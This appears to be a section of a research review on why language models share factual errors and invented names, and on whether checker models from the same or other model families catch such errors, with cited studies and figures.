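Invented names in computer programs show how hard it is to tell why models make the same mistakes. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 55% of the invented module names in its tests of the programming language Rust came from more than one model. The paper suggests that incomplete pretraining data may be the cause. That could explain why the models had to guess, but they may have arrived at the same names by following the same naming conventions. They may also have copied the names from training text, as HALoGEN's searches suggest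 for some invented Python packages.

Questions about things that don't exist provide the clearest evidence that models make similar guesses. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model made up a concept and wrote a four-option question about it, marking one option as correct. Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families chose the marked option 54% of the time on average, compared with 25% by chance. They couldn't have learned the answer from training data because the concept was invented. The marked option may have sounded more plausible than the others, and a false claim written by one model could likewise sound plausible to a checker.

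Models can share some answering habits because of the test format. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they should if the questions need the same missing knowledge. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Only a marginal pattern remained after Ali removed the effect of letters on guesses. This is evidence against large shared blocks of missing knowledge in that test, but not against isolated gaps, because a model can lack one person's birthday and still know another's.

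Training a model on another model's output can pass on both knowledge and errors. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that judge models prefer the outputs of related models, including models trained on the judges' own outputs. It also points out that agreement alone cannot show whether two models reasoned independently, saw the same test questions in training, or inherited habits from a common source. The share of errors due to each cause is therefore unknown.

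### Checkers from the same family and from other families

A checker from another family should help if its training text fills some of the answerer's gaps. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku and mathematics to science and social-science questions. They measured a checker's value by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the answerer's accuracy. In the birthday example, the gains are 23 percentage points for the independent checker, 12 for the same-gaps checker and 0 for the same-errors checker.

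Averaged over all problems, models gained most from checkers in other families, less from checkers in their own family and least from checking themselves. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the answerer's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Gains were smaller on questions that required knowledge than on mathematics and logic. The study counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although they come from one developer and may share training text, so its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of different training corpora.

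Gorbett and colleagues found much less benefit from pairing models from different families. They tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes to read each model's verdict. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

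Their formula shows why the benefit is small. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each checker accepts only 15% of false claims, that share falls to 6.8%. A somewhat more accurate checker from the same model family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

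Other comparisons also favour using checkers from different model families, but they test other skills. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that judges of product labels had correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), misleading appeals to authority lowered Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy on factual questions to 66.5%, and a second check within the Qwen family raised it to 74.0%. A checker from another family did better on three of the four kinds of misleading cue. This experiment mainly tests resistance to pressure, because a model can know the answer and still follow the cue.

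For isolated facts, a smaller model from the same family looks like a particularly poor checker. Davidson and colleagues found that the smaller GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models rarely recalled a fact that the largest model in their family had missed. In Aijaz and colleagues' data, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 also lacked 98% of the facts missing from the 31-billion-parameter version. Larger models in the family are more promising because they have learned facts that the smaller ones haven't.

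There is limited evidence on whether a checker from a different model family catches more factual errors. None of these comparisons tested same-family and cross-family checkers with equal knowledge on the same wrong answers about isolated facts. If a checker from another family does better, the cause could be its different training text, but it could also be that the checker knows more, flags errors more readily or has different habits.

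### Cross-examination and agreement

A checker can sometimes expose an error without knowing the fact. In *LM vs LM* (2023), an examiner model questions another model over several turns, looking for answers that contradict its original claim. The paper reports substantially better detection of factual errors. The method should work well on unstable guesses, such as the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, whichever model family the examiner comes from. It should work less well when the examined model has learned a false date and repeats it consistently.

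Consistent errors can be common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered the same difficult science questions 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) found that other models help identify these errors. When a model kept giving the same answer, the models in a small group disagreed more if that answer was wrong.

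Using a different model as the checker doesn't catch all of these errors. In a small exploratory comparison, Ding found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. The questions were multiple-choice and often required reasoning, so the result doesn't show how often the two families share false beliefs about isolated facts.
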